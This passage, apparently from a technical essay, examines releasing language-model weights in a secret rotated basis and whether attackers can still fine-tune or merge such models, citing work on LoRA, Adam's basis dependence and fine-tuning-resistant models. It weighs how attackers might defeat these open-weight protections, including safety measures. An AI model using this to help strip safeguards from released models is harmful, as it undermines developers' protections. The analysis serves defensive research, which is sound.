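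Their method, TinyLoRA, computes the main singular directions of each weight matrix and learns only how to recombine them. Rotating the matrix rotates these directions with it and doesn't change the singular values, so the method should work about as well in a secret basis, though Morris's group did not test this. The group found that supervised training, which uses examples of correct answers, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance. The result may therefore not extend to teaching a model new facts, but it shows that an edit can be tiny without depending on the original coordinates.

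### Training in an unfamiliar basis

Even if a dense update exists in the secret basis, the attacker has to find it by training. Plain gradient descent takes the same path in any rotated basis, apart from the rotation, but Adam's path depends on the basis.

Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, measured the effect by running Adam in a rotated parameter space. Mixing all the parameters together slowed training by 16% for GPT-2 and 96% for a small image transformer, but no function-preserving transform mixes parameters that widely. In the matrices that read from the hidden state, rotating that state rotates only the weights that lead into each neuron, which caused no significant slowdown. In the matrices that write to the hidden state, it rotates the weights that lead out of each neuron, which was worse for Adam but less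 harmful than mixing whole layers or the whole network.

The group trained its models from scratch, so the figures may not apply to fine-tuning. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) comes somewhat closer with an experiment on LoRA. It compares pairs of updates that begin with the same function but use different internal coordinates. Adam took them along different paths from the first step, yet their losses on new text ended within 0.0008 nats of each other, a negligible difference. Singh rotated the update's internal coordinates, not the model's, so this is only indirect evidence about a secret basis. An attacker worried about Adam could also use gradient descent or Muon, which rotations don't affect.

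Developers already fine-tune rotated models for ordinary reasons. *RoLoRA* (2024) rotates Llama models to spread out their outliers, then trains them with LoRA. With both weights and hidden values stored in four bits, the resulting models scored up to 14.6 points higher on MMLU, a broad exam, than models trained with ordinary LoRA. A rotation can therefore make it easier to run an edited copy on cheap hardware.

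Choi suggests that an owner could interfere more with training by using an invertible matrix that stretches some directions and squeezes others. The model still computes the same function, but a single step size may be too large in some directions and too small in others. In Choi's simulation, training worked much less well in the released coordinates with the same budget, though more steps or better tuning could make up for this. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, prove that a sufficiently informed attacker can undo a broad class of weight-rewriting methods that slow further training, with overhead linear in model size.

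Some designers therefore try to build resistance to fine-tuning into the model itself. In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) concentrate most of what a model learns during pre-training in a small part of the network and keep its location secret. They report that fine-tuning without knowing the location consistently gives poorer results. But the owner has to choose the location early in training and can't change it later the way they could replace a key.

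### If nobody ever found the basis

Choi leaves attempts to recover the basis to future work, so nobody has tested the scheme against an L2 attacker. The attacks on merging defences suggest that an attacker with a public checkpoint could often defeat it. But suppose a company trained a model from scratch and released it in a secret basis, and no attacker ever found the rotation.

The basis would then stop outsiders from directly applying task vectors, LoRA updates and other tools the company built in the original coordinates. It would also prevent simple merges with the company's other models, unless someone found another way to align them. Diagonal edits to the hidden state would need more parameters and perhaps more data. The company could give the key to selected partners, who could then use all of these tools as usual. This protection might be worth having, since it takes the company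 very little effort, but it would not stop a competitor from selling access to the model or training it for a new purpose.

An undiscovered basis could protect more if the company also withheld part of the model, as the client does in ConjFormer. Even then, an attacker might be able to train a replacement for that part without finding the rotation. Zhang and Goldstein's retrained embedding table ended up in the old basis after a few billion tokens, far fewer than developers use to train such a model from scratch. But repairing the mismatched layers in Long's experiment took more than half as much training as an equally good new model needed. The protection from an undiscovered basis therefore depends largely on how much of the model an attacker would have to retrain.
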